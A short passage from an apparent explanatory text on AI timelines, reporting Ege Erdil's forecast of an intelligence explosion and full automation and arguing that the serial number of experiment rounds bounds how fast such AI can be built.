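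Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion published by Patel, Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The lower bounds are compatible with both forecasts, because no theorem fixes how many rounds of experiments it takes to build such an AI or how long each round takes. If it takes 100 rounds, each depending on the last, the work takes about two years at one round per week and more than eight at one per month.
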